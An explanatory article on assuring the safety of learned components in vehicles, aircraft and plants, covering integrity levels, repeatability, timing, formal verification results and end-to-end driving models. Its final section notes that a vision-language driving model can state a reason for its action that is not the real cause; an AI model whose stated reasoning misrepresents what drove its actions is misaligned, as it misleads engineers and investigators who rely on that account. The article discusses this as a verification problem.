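# Safety and assurance of AI in industrial and transportation systems: predictability, graceful degradation and audit trails

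## Why accuracy alone does not make a learned component safe

Safety assurance of AI in industrial and transportation systems is the branch of engineering that deals with machines whose behaviour comes partly from machine learning. Cars, aircraft, trains, ships, factory robots and chemical plants have run for decades on software written by engineers. Machine learning replaces some of that code with a mathematical model, usually a neural network. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a collection of examples. A part built this way is called a learned component. It may find pedestrians in a camera image, line up an aircraft with a runway, or estimate the temperature inside a reactor where no sensor fits.

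Developers usually judge a learned component by its accuracy, the share of test examples on which its output is correct. Safety engineers also need to know how wrong the other outputs can be, how the rest of the machine responds to them, and whether anyone can later determine what went wrong.

### Hazard, risk and integrity levels

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. A car driving towards a person its software has failed to detect is in a hazardous state, even if the person steps aside or a driver brakes and no harm follows. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, defines a system as safe when its risk is below a tolerable level. Risk cannot be reduced to zero, and the tolerable level is a social choice that varies with the use.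 The same aircraft, for example, has a different tolerable risk in commercial service than in military service.

Functional safety is the discipline of keeping the risk from malfunctioning electronics and software acceptably low. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) uses an electric motor as an example in the guide to its general standard, IEC 61508. A sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat provides functional safety because the protection depends on a device responding correctly to its inputs. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, since it does not have to respond to anything.

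The guide also works through the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis establishes that when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. A risk assessment then establishes how reliably the protection must do this, given how bad the injury could be and how often people open the cover. IEC 61508 expresses the required reliability as one of four safety integrity levels (SIL), and the blade guard gets SIL 2.

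Each level corresponds to a band of failure rates. For a function that has to act once a year or less, such as a plant's emergency shutdown, the measure is the probability that it fails when needed. For a function that acts more often or continuously, such as speed control, the measure is dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
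| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, expresses the low-demand column as counts. A SIL 4 function may fail dangerously at most once in 10,000 demands, and a SIL 1 function at most once in ten. The target covers the whole chain from sensor to actuator. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains that engineers add up the hourly dangerous failure rates of the parts, and the sum has to stay under the limit. A learned detector at the front of the chain can therefore use only part of that limit, because the computer and the brakes also add to the total.

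Cars use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, and aviation uses design assurance levels from E up to A. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023), a survey, puts the dangerous failure rate for the most critical systems, including aircraft systems at level A, at around 10⁻⁹ per hour. That is one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of uninterrupted running. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would accumulate a billion hours in about 33 years. The rate is far too low for ordinary testing to demonstrate.

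### Malfunction and insufficiency

Random hardware faults occur when parts wear out or a stray disturbance flips a bit in memory, and engineers can estimate from experience how often they happen. Systematic faults are mistakes in the specification or design, and they are present from the first day. Ron Bell, a former chair of the IEC's working group on functional safety, describes how such a mistake can stay hidden until a particular combination of inputs or an environmental condition triggers it. Every copy of the product contains the same mistake, so a second identical unit gives no protection against it.

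ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, addresses both kinds of malfunction, but driver-assistance systems exposed a gap in it. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues explain that these systems could fail even when nothing in the electronics or software was broken, for instance when the perception algorithm's training had not covered the road conditions. A hazardous limitation in a system that works as built is called a functional insufficiency. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse.

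A self-driving car can miss a pedestrian because of a random hardware fault, a systematic fault or an insufficiency. A random hardware fault may have flipped a bit and corrupted a number inside the neural network. A systematic fault may have come from a programmer who swapped the red and blue channels of the image before it reached the network. With an insufficiency, everything ran as intended, but the network could not handle the scene, such as a pedestrian crouching under a reflective blanket unlike anything in the training images. Memory checks and code review, the usual remedies for the first two, do not address an insufficiency. It calls for more varied data, a different kind of sensor, or tighter limits on where the car may drive.

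The boundary between the standards is less sharp than their titles imply. A gap in the training data is also a design mistake that every copy of the component shares, and Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues treat model training and data quality as part of managing systematic errors. In practice, developers use the standards together, applying ISO 21448 to the limits of the learned function, ISO 26262 to the chips and code that run it, and, more recently, ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI elements themselves.

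### Where learning breaks the chain of evidence

Ordinary software is also too complex to test in every state. The IEC concedes that nobody can in practice determine every failure mode of a programmable system, and its standard relies on a disciplined process as much as on testing. Engineers draw that process as a V. The left side runs down from requirements through design to code, and the right side runs up through tests of each stage against what they wrote on the left. They link every safety requirement to the code that fulfils it and to the test that checks it. A reviewer of the blade guard can trace the "5 mm" requirement to the comparison in the program and to the tests that lift the cover by 4 mm and by 6 mm. The reviewer can also trace code back to its requirement, and code that serves no requirement should not be in the program.

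A learned component has no written specification to start from. Engineers train a network to detect pedestrians because nobody can define, in terms of pixel values, what makes an image contain one. According to the National Academies, the training examples are the specification. It is always incomplete, since no one can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Safety then depends on a smoothness assumption, that the right output for an input between two training examples lies between their two labels. "Between" is hard to define for images, because every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel.

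Engineers also cannot trace a requirement to the part of a learned component that implements it. When the blade program fails a test, an engineer can trace the failure to a line of code. If a neural network misses a pedestrian, though, the engineer faces millions or billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and cannot identify which ones represent "pedestrian". The National Academies conclude that reviewers cannot find the gaps in a large network's coverage by inspecting it.

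A learned component's behaviour depends on its training data, sometimes in ways its developers did not intend. The committee cites a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Test photographs from the same collection would contain the same snow, so a high accuracy score would hide the flaw. Training also minimises the average error, which an algorithm can lower by becoming less accurate on rare cases and more accurate on common ones. If the rare cases later become common, for example because the manufacturer starts selling a car in a snowier country, the error rate rises even though nobody has changed the component.

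A learned component can also give a wrong answer with high confidence. A conventional program can reject a value outside the range its programmers specified, but a typical classifier with ten categories divides its scores among those ten, so it labels an object of an eleventh kind as one of them, and the score may be high. Classifiers can also fail on inputs that look ordinary. A change to an image too slight for people to notice led AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, to classify a school bus as an ostrich.

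Developers can calibrate a component's confidence scores so that its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated component assigns a 99 percent probability to a set of places where a pedestrian may go next, the pedestrian ends up in one of them 99 percent of the time. This helps the rest of the machine act cautiously when it should. But engineers have to calibrate on data that resemble what the component will meet in service, so calibration has the same dependence on data that it was supposed to manage.

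### The operational design domain

Designers can recover part of the missing specification by restricting the conditions in which the system operates. The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated system is the set of stated conditions, such as places, speeds, weather and traffic, in which its designers intend it to work. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within an ODD, which might be limited to motorways in daylight and good weather. The ODD gives testers a list of situations to cover and the operator a rule for when the system must not drive.

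Something has to enforce the rule. Satellite positioning can establish whether the car is on a motorway, but detecting fog may take a camera and another learned component. The National Academies point out that when this component is wrong, the system is also wrong about whether the car is within its operational design domain (ODD).

It is also easy to confuse the ODD with the coverage of the training data. The designers specify the ODD, and it may include conditions, such as rain at dusk, that are almost absent from the data. Performance will drop in those conditions even though the car is still operating within its ODD. On open roads, new kinds of vehicles and obstacles appear inside any ODD, however carefully designers define it. Many industrial robots and warehouse vehicles face less of this problem because their surroundings are reasonably predictable.

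### From error rate to hazard rate

How large is the shortfall? The National Academies compare the 97.0 percent accuracy of a leading image classifier on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹ as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. They conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot bridge the gap between 97 and 99.9999999 percent. (A later chapter gives the pair as 95 and 99.99999999 percent, which has one nine too many for 10⁻⁹.)

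The conclusion is sound, but the comparison is rough. The 97 percent comes from a 2019 paper, while the committee's work reflects what was known at the end of 2024. More seriously, the accuracy is measured per photograph, while the targets in IEC 61508 and in aviation are measured in failures per hour. To convert one to the other, an engineer has to know how many images the system processes in an hour and how many errors it takes to create a hazard.

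A much better detector that is right on 99.99 percent of frames, with a camera running at ten frames a second, would still err on 3.6 of the 36,000 frames it processes each hour. Compared directly with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, that error rate is 3.6 billion times too high.

Most of these errors hurt nobody. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m between frames, so if the detector loses a pedestrian in one frame and finds her in the next, the tracking software can estimate her position in the missed frame from earlier ones. Other errors make no difference to the driving, such as labelling a parked van as a car.

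Errors that persist across frames are more serious. Ten missed frames in a row last one second, during which the vehicle travels 14 m. Suppose the tracker can bridge three missed frames but drops the pedestrian at the fourth. If errors were independent between frames, the probability of four in a row would be (10⁻⁴)⁴, or 10⁻¹⁶. Over 36,000 frames, that would give a rate of 3.6 × 10⁻¹² per hour, nearly 300 times lower than the aircraft target.

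The calculation is wrong because consecutive frames are not independent. They show nearly the same scene, with the same pose and shadow, to a network with the same gap in its training data. Bell makes the equivalent point about duplicated hardware. The probability that two channels fail together is the product of their separate failure probabilities only when the faults are random, and a shared mistake in the specification makes both fail at once.

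Suppose instead that the frame after a wrong one is also wrong 90 percent of the time. The overall accuracy can still be 99.99 percent, but the 3.6 errors an hour now come in runs that average ten frames, or 0.36 runs an hour. Of these runs, 73 percent last at least four frames, so the tracker drops an object 0.26 times an hour, or about once every four hours.

Both detectors have the same accuracy, but their rates of dropped objects differ by a factor of roughly 70 billion. The 90 percent is assumed for illustration. For a real detector, engineers have to measure how errors cluster, using continuous recordings and measuring separately for each situation that matters. They cannot get this figure from a test on isolated images. Not every dropped object leads to a collision, so they also have to estimate the rate of harm separately.

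Radar and lidar (laser ranging) can perform well where a camera fails, and the National Academies recommend them for that reason. Two networks trained on the same labelled images are a weaker combination, because a mistake in the labels affects both.

### Three demands on the whole system

If no learned component can reach the required failure rate alone, the system around it has to make up the difference. The National Academies define the engineer's task as reaching that rate with parts that individually cannot. In 2023, Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues found no generally accepted method for developing safety-critical systems with AI, and functional-safety standards had not recommended AI techniques for such use. Their survey does include precedents, such as a railway interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting train routes. Engineers had built it to SIL 4 by 1991 with an optimisation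 algorithm and a separate checker on its results, but without a neural network.

Engineers who build industrial and transportation systems with learned components face three requirements that accuracy does not measure: predictability, graceful degradation and audit trails. A component is predictable if its outputs, and the time it takes to produce them, stay within limits known in advance. Hazard analysis relies on these limits. If an analyst assumes that a controller never commands more than a certain steering angle, but it occasionally does, the analysis does not cover the car's actual behaviour.

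Graceful degradation means losing function in planned steps, each of which is safe. It guards against sudden failure when the system meets something it cannot handle. A car whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 m ahead can slow down and leave more room, which also gives the sensors a better view. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so it needs different steps.

An audit trail is a protected, time-ordered record from which others can reconstruct what a system sensed, decided and did, and which software version it was running. It covers the machine in operation, whereas the "auditability" that Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues discuss concerns whether outsiders can examine how developers built and verified the machine. The record helps people explain a failure without having to rely only on the manufacturer's account. It also helps prevent failures, because the National Academies want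 developers to collect the novel situations that a system meets in service, retrain the component on them and verify it again, which developers can do only if those situations were recorded.

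## Making outputs repeatable, timely and bounded

Engineers use the word "predictable" for four different properties. A network that decides when a car should brake is repeatable if the same camera image always produces the same decision, and timely if the decision always reaches the brakes in time. Its response is bounded if a small change in the image cannot turn "brake" into "don't brake". It is predictable to people if the driver behind can anticipate the braking. A network can have some of these properties without the others, and none of them makes its decisions correct. For example, a network that never braked would be repeatable, timely and bounded, but unsafe.

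### The same input, the same output

On parallel hardware, a trained network sometimes gives different outputs for identical inputs. Running the network consists mostly of multiplications and long sums, and because computers round, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, since it rounds 100.4 to 100 each time, but calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem in the last digits they keep. A graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs thousands of calculations at once, splits a long sum among many threads. If it adds their partial results as they finish, the order can change from run to run.

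Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues measured the effect in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024). Shuffling a list of a million random numbers changed its sum by two or three parts in 10¹⁵. The differences were larger in a small network that classifies scientific papers by their citations. The researchers trained it 1,000 times on the same data and got 1,000 different sets of weights, though all the copies performed about equally well. Even with the weights fixed, about 12 percent of the output values differed from those of a deterministic run, and the average relative difference across the outputs was under three parts in a million.

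A difference that small changes what the car does only when a score is near a threshold. If the car brakes when the score exceeds 0.5, it brakes at 0.500001 but not at 0.499999. More often, the difference makes debugging harder, because an engineer who reruns a failure or replays it from logs may not see it again.

The remedy is to fix the order of addition, which slows computation by widely varying amounts. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that a deterministic sum ran less than 0.2 percent slower than the fastest version on one GPU and 7.8 percent slower on another. For an operation that adds values into selected rows of a table, the deterministic version took 161 microseconds instead of 12.8. The whole citation network took 3.92 ms instead of 2.17 ms. It took 0.066 ms on a Groq chip that schedules every step in advance, but some of the researchers worked for a Groq subsidiary. They also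 found the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, unreliable on this point, because they got an error when they requested a deterministic version of one operation.

Changing the chip can also change the result. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that a single GPU usually gives the same result each time, but different generations may add numbers in different orders and round differently inside their matrix units, in ways the manufacturer does not document. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) notes that Nvidia's documentation for its neural-network library does not guarantee bitwise-identical results across architectures. A developer who tests a network in a data centre and then installs it in a car has therefore tested a slightly different function, and needs to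 repeat at least part of the testing on the car's computer.

Another remedy is to do the arithmetic in 8-bit integers. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits in the register, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. But rounding the weights to 256 levels changes the network, so developers have to repeat all the accuracy tests on the changed version.

Language models on shared servers have another source of variation. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributes it mainly to the server's load, in an analysis quoted by Willison (2025). The server groups requests into batches, the batch size varies with demand, and the arithmetic changes with the batch size. This affects a plant operator's assistant that calls a shared server, but not a car that processes its own camera frames in fixed batches.

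Repeatability also requires the network to stop learning. Developers of safety-critical components usually freeze the weights before release, so that the network in service is the one they tested. If cars kept learning separately, two of the same model would start to behave differently as they drove on different roads, and the test results would no longer apply to either. Even with frozen weights, a tracker that remembers earlier frames can respond differently to the same image, so reproducing its output requires its memory as well as its input.

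Freezing everything may hurt performance. The National Academies warn that a single model made robust to every change in conditions may be extremely conservative and perform poorly, and they call for research on combining robustness with real-time adaptation. Adaptation is easier to defend when the weights stay frozen and the system adjusts only the one or two numbers that calibrate its confidence. A car that forecasts where a pedestrian will walk can check the forecast within seconds, so it has the data to make the correction. With so few adjustable numbers, engineers can set limits on them and test the whole permitted range before release.

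### Answers on time

A correct output can still cause harm if it arrives late. Suppose a car is 1 m to the right of its lane centre, and on every cycle the controller steers it back by the offset it measures. With fresh measurements, the car is centred after one cycle. If each measurement is one cycle old, the car reaches the centre, but the controller then steers left by the 1 m measured a cycle earlier, which puts the car 1 m to the left of centre. The offset then runs 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on without settling. With a delay of two cycles, the swings grow.

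Designers can allow for a known delay. If the controller corrects half the offset instead of all of it, the car can settle despite the one-cycle delay. But designers need to know the maximum delay, because a system that usually responds in 20 ms and occasionally in 200 ms may be harder to control than one that always takes 50 ms.

The worst-case execution time (WCET) of a program is the longest it can take on given hardware, over all inputs and all starting states of the hardware. Timing a million runs gives only a lower limit on the WCET, since the next run may be slower. The WCET is easier to bound for a standard feed-forward neural network because the network does the same number of multiplications for every input. Most of the variation in its running time comes from the hardware and from other programs running on it.

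Shared caches are one cause of unpredictable timing. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and fetching data from main memory instead can take many times longer. When programs share a cache, one can push out data that another is about to need. An analyst who cannot rule this out has to assume that it happens at every read, which gives a safe limit far above the usual time. GPUs add their own interference because many tasks compete for the same memory and the hardware controls their order. *MultiVic* (2025), which proposes a processor designed for predictable timing, states that GPUs are not time-predictable. Many real-time multi-core chips prevent cores from competing for memory access by giving each one fixed time slots on the memory bus, but this wastes capacity when a core has nothing to fetch. GPU methods built on worst-case times have a similar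 problem, as they often sacrifice throughput or give overly pessimistic estimates, according to *DARIS* (2025).

*Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) reports timing tests of networks meant for fusion control loops that run up to a thousand times a second. One network missed 19,935 of its 20,000 deadlines when four other busy processes shared its processor core. It still missed 18,937 on a powerful GPU, presumably because the thread that feeds the GPU had to wait for the core. Giving the task real-time priority, so that ordinary processes could not displace it, solved the problem. For one software package, the slowest cycle on the processor core was then at most 29.2 microseconds above the median. Running less often slowed one network, which took 88.8 microseconds at 1,000 runs a second and 228 at 400, because the core slows down when it has little to do.

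Even when a task has priority, it still depends on the operating system. In a conventional design, the main processor detects a new camera frame, starts the GPU, waits for it and passes on the result, and each handover can be delayed. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) moved the whole cycle onto the GPU, which then checks for new frames itself. They also made it run the processing steps one after another, since launching them in parallel adds variation. On a camera-to-display system at 60 frames a second, the variation in total delay fell from 4.83 ms to 0.66 ms, and the part due to software fell from 1.70 ms to 0.01 ms. The researchers work for Nvidia, which makes the GPUs. Their measurements do not establish a worst-case limit, but they show that much of the unpredictability came from the coordination around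 the network.

Reducing one kind of unpredictability can also increase another. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) describes a proposal from an ISO/IEC technical report to run several different networks on the same input and take a vote on their outputs, which makes the answer less dependent on any one network. If the networks share a GPU, they compete for its memory, and a vote that needs every output has to wait for the slowest network.

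### Bounding the response to small changes

AlexNet mistook the school bus for an ostrich because of an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that an algorithm has chosen in order to flip the output. The algorithm calculates whether brightening each pixel raises or lowers the score of the wrong label. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that score, and repeats this while keeping each pixel's total change within a set limit. Each change is invisible, but their effects add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. If each moves by 1/255 of the brightness range, and a full-range change in one value would shift the score by 0.01 on average, the combined shift is about 5.9, which may well be enough to change the label.

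Engineers state the opposite property, local robustness, as a formula. Let fⱼ(x) be the score that the network gives label j on input x, and let c be the correct label. The network is locally robust at x with radius ε if

f_c(x′) > fⱼ(x′) for every label j ≠ c and every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

Testing can refute this by finding a single bad x′, but it cannot try every x′. Formal verification calculates with the whole set of inputs at once. Here is a network small enough to verify by hand. It takes two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, and its two hidden neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

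h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The car brakes if y is positive. For readings of (1.0, 0.5), h₁ is 1.5 and h₂ is 0.5, so y is 0.5 and the car brakes. The simplest way to check whether it would still brake if both readings could be off by up to ε is to use interval bounds. This method carries the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity through the network.

| ε | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Range of y | Verdict |
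|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 | proven |
| 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.3 to 1.3 | undecided |
| 0.3 | 0.9 to 2.1 | 0 to 1.1 | −0.7 to 1.6 | undecided |

For ε = 0.1, the lowest possible y is 1.3 − 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the car always brakes. For ε = 0.2, the lower limit is negative, but only because the method combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which would require x₁ to be low and high at the same time. A better method keeps h₁ and h₂ as formulas in x₁ and x₂. Both stay positive over the whole range, so the ReLUs change nothing and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5. Since x₂ is at least 0.3, y is at least 0.1, and the property holds.

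For ε = 0.3 the difference x₁ − x₂ can be negative, so the second ReLU may be on or off, and the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If it is off, y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, and since x₂ ≥ x₁ ≥ 0.7, y is at least 0.9. If it is on, y = 2x₂ − 0.5 again, but x₂ can now fall to 0.2, making y −0.1. The readings (1.0, 0.2) are a counterexample for which the car would fail to brake.

Every neuron that can be on or off doubles the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases. Research has therefore focused on tighter formulas, which show whether more neurons are on or off without splitting them into separate cases, and on choosing which neurons to split first.

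### From ACAS Xu to the verifiers of 2026

The best-known early proofs concerned ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its logic filled a table of about two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in about three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers describing an encounter with another aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, an algorithm that extended a standard method for linear problems to ReLU networks and split cases only when necessary. It could check statements such as "if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises clear of conflict" over a continuous range of encounters.

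The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each, and the original checks took from seconds to days, with some never finishing. The networks are now an easy benchmark in the annual competition of verification tools. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Four tools refuted all 50 queries in a new set on monotonicity, which means that an output always moves in one direction as an input changes, so a network that passes one set of properties can still fail another.

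α,β-CROWN won the competition with a refined form of the formula-keeping method described above. Its results on six of the tasks were:

| Task | Parameters | Queries | Proven | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
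| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, weights of ±1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool handled all 18 queries on VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, though some of these allowed changes to only a single pixel. It left more than a third of the transformer queries open, although those networks are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent vision systems, multiply varying quantities by one another, and the products are hard to bound tightly with formulas. The tested transformers had two or three layers and classified only about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly.

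Two of those three traffic-sign networks had accuracies above 95 percent on German signs, yet the tool found a label-changing perturbation for 36 of the 45 queries and proved none robust. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. On a benchmark of small photographs, Ladner and colleagues list a network trained this way that classifies 83.5 percent of images correctly but is provably robust to changes of up to 2/255 on only 66.0 percent. For another, trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

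In 2025 the National Academies, citing the 2023 competition, judged that verification was orders of magnitude behind the best perception models. They listed VGG-16 among the unsolved challenges of scale, so the complete result for that network is an advance on the position they described. The transformer results suggest that their overall judgment still stands.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 returned at least one incorrect result or lacked a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, far more than the winner. But the designers of that task had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the task was unlikely to expose a false proof, and ACT had incurred penalties for wrong results on other tasks. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second overall and had no penalties. The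 organisers want tools eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check, which would make it less important who or what wrote the tools.

Rounding also affects verification, because most verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic and the installed network does not use it. In a set of 50 queries about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and two other tools each reported counterexamples to 17. These add up to 51, so at least one query has both a proof and a counterexample. This is probably because the organisers accept counterexamples that miss the output limit by up to 10⁻⁴ but do not treat them as refuting a proof. A developer can avoid relying on such borderline cases by requiring a margin larger than the rounding error.

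### Why a pixel proof does not show that pedestrians are seen

A local robustness proof shows that a network gives the same answer for an image with a known label and for nearly identical images. It doesn't cover a pedestrian in a new photograph, because a new photograph is never within a few brightness steps of an old one at every pixel. If the pedestrian takes one step, thousands of pixels change by far more than any radius used in the competition.

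One of the indoor-robot tasks models camera movement instead of arbitrary pixel changes, which is closer to what a robot experiences. The best tools proved 93 of 100 queries, but the permitted movement is on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or 0.00025 degrees of rotation, which a camera on a moving vehicle constantly exceeds.

Shifts such as a change in the weather are harder still to handle because, as the National Academies point out, they often cannot be written as simple changes to pixels. The Academies suggest training a second network to generate the variations and then verifying both networks together. This works on small problems. Six tools settled all 72 queries on a task with slanted handwritten digits, proving 64 and refuting 8. In another task, a generator draws a vehicle at a given distance and another network estimates the distance from the image. The best tools proved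 8 of 21 queries and refuted 12. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they don't cover wet asphalt at night if the generator has never learned to draw it.

Verification is more useful where the inputs are few and have physical meaning, as in ACAS Xu or a cruise controller that receives distance and speed, because an engineer can write down the dangerous region of inputs and check all of it. The network that estimates the distance from a camera image still needs other safeguards, such as tests on varied data, runtime monitors, and backup controllers simple enough to verify.

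### Behaviour that people can anticipate

Other road users cannot inspect the network, so they judge a car by what it does. A driver following a car through a town expects it to brake for red lights and pedestrians, and watches for them. When an automated car brakes for a shadow, the driver behind has no warning except the brake lights.

How quickly an automated car cancels a false alarm matters as well as how often it raises one. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the gap shrinks by the speed the automated car loses multiplied by 1.5 seconds. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a one-second gap is 13.9 m. If the automated car brakes at 6 m/s² for one second and then cancels the false alarm, it loses 6 m/s and the gap shrinks by 9 m. If it brakes to a standstill, the cars collide, because the driver behind would need a gap of 21 m to stop in time.

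Drivers call this phantom braking. In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking with driver assistance switched on. Complaints are a weak measure of frequency, since most drivers never file one, and some who do may have missed a real reason for the car to brake.

A developer can reduce false braking by requiring more evidence before the car acts, but the car then responds later to real hazards. Uber made this trade-off in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the software waited one second after detecting an emergency before responding, because the developers were worried about false alarms. Better perception reduces both false alarms and late responses.

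Hesitation causes trouble at lower speeds. At a junction without lights, drivers and pedestrians work out who goes first from small movements. A car that creeps forward, stops and creeps again gives contradictory signals, and someone may step out just as it moves off. Planning software can cause this when two options score almost equally and the higher-scoring one changes from cycle to cycle. A common remedy is to make the planner keep its choice unless another option becomes better by a clear margin or there is an emergency. Similarly, when a robot arm working beside people takes the shortest path, a worker may be unsure which part it is reaching for. A slightly longer path can make the target obvious early.

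Operators and safety drivers need to anticipate the machine's limits as well as its movements. Even an alert operator will not intervene if he believes that the car has detected a cyclist. The National Academies recommend that designers work through scenarios to find where the user's understanding of the system differs from its actual state. Designers can collect such cases early by having a hidden person simulate the machine while users say aloud what they think it is doing.

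### End-to-end and vision-language driving models

Conventional driving software has separate modules that list the objects around the car, predict where they will go, and plan a path. An end-to-end model replaces these modules with one network, usually trained on recordings of human driving, that turns sensor data into a path. A vision-language model starts from a network trained on large amounts of text and images and may write out its reasoning before it gives a path.

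Developers argue that the modular chain discards information. A planner that receives only a box labelled "pedestrian" cannot take into account that she is looking at her phone. They also expect models trained on a broad collection of images and text to handle rare situations better. Nobody writes a rule for a mattress sliding off a lorry, but such a model has learned something about what mattresses are and how they behave.

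Critics object that the intermediate results were where engineers could set requirements and run checks. A team can demand that the perception module find 99.9 percent of pedestrians within 60 m, measure it, and fix that module if it falls short. The Tempe investigation shows the value of this after a crash. Investigators established that the car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and that it kept changing its classification of her among vehicle, bicycle and "other", discarding her earlier movements each time. If a network goes straight from images to a path, investigators have the images and the path, and they have to infer what lay between. (Those intermediate steps did not save the pedestrian, of course. Somebody has to check them before the crash.)

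The published evidence on rare situations is favourable but does not show whether end-to-end driving systems handle them better than good modular ones. Nvidia reported in 2025 that its vision-language model Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12 percent more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only paths. Both versions are end-to-end, so the result supports adding written reasoning but offers no comparison with a modular system. Accuracy here means closeness to the path a human drove, which can be a misleading measure. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that a simple planner that knew only the car's own motion, and saw no images, scored about as well as camera-based models on a popular benchmark in which most of the driving was straight ahead. A fair test would have an end-to-end system and a modular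 one each drive the same car, in simulation or on the road, so that their mistakes affect what happens next.

The critics' case is strongest on verification. The National Academies consider it infeasible to scale existing methods to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose networks from which vision-language models derive. The competition's struggles with transformers of under 80,000 parameters support this view. Timing is an easier problem. A model that writes out its reasoning one word at a time takes longer when it writes more, so engineers have to cap the length. Nvidia reports a delay of 99 ms for Alpamayo-R1 in a car. When Waymo presented its experimental end-to-end model EMMA in 2024, it acknowledged that the model needed a lot of computation, could process only a few image frames and did not use lidar or radar.

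Written reasoning restores the missing intermediate steps only if the vehicle's path depends on it. A model can write "slowing for the pedestrian" when it actually slowed because the car ahead did. Nvidia reported a 37 percent improvement in consistency after giving Alpamayo-R1 additional training to make its actions agree with its stated reasons, so its earlier training evidently had not ensured that agreement. Even full agreement would not prove that the reason caused the action. The same doubt applies to end-to-end networks that also display detected objects, because the planner may be using other features. Engineers can test for this by deleting a pedestrian from the intermediate result and seeing whether the path changes.

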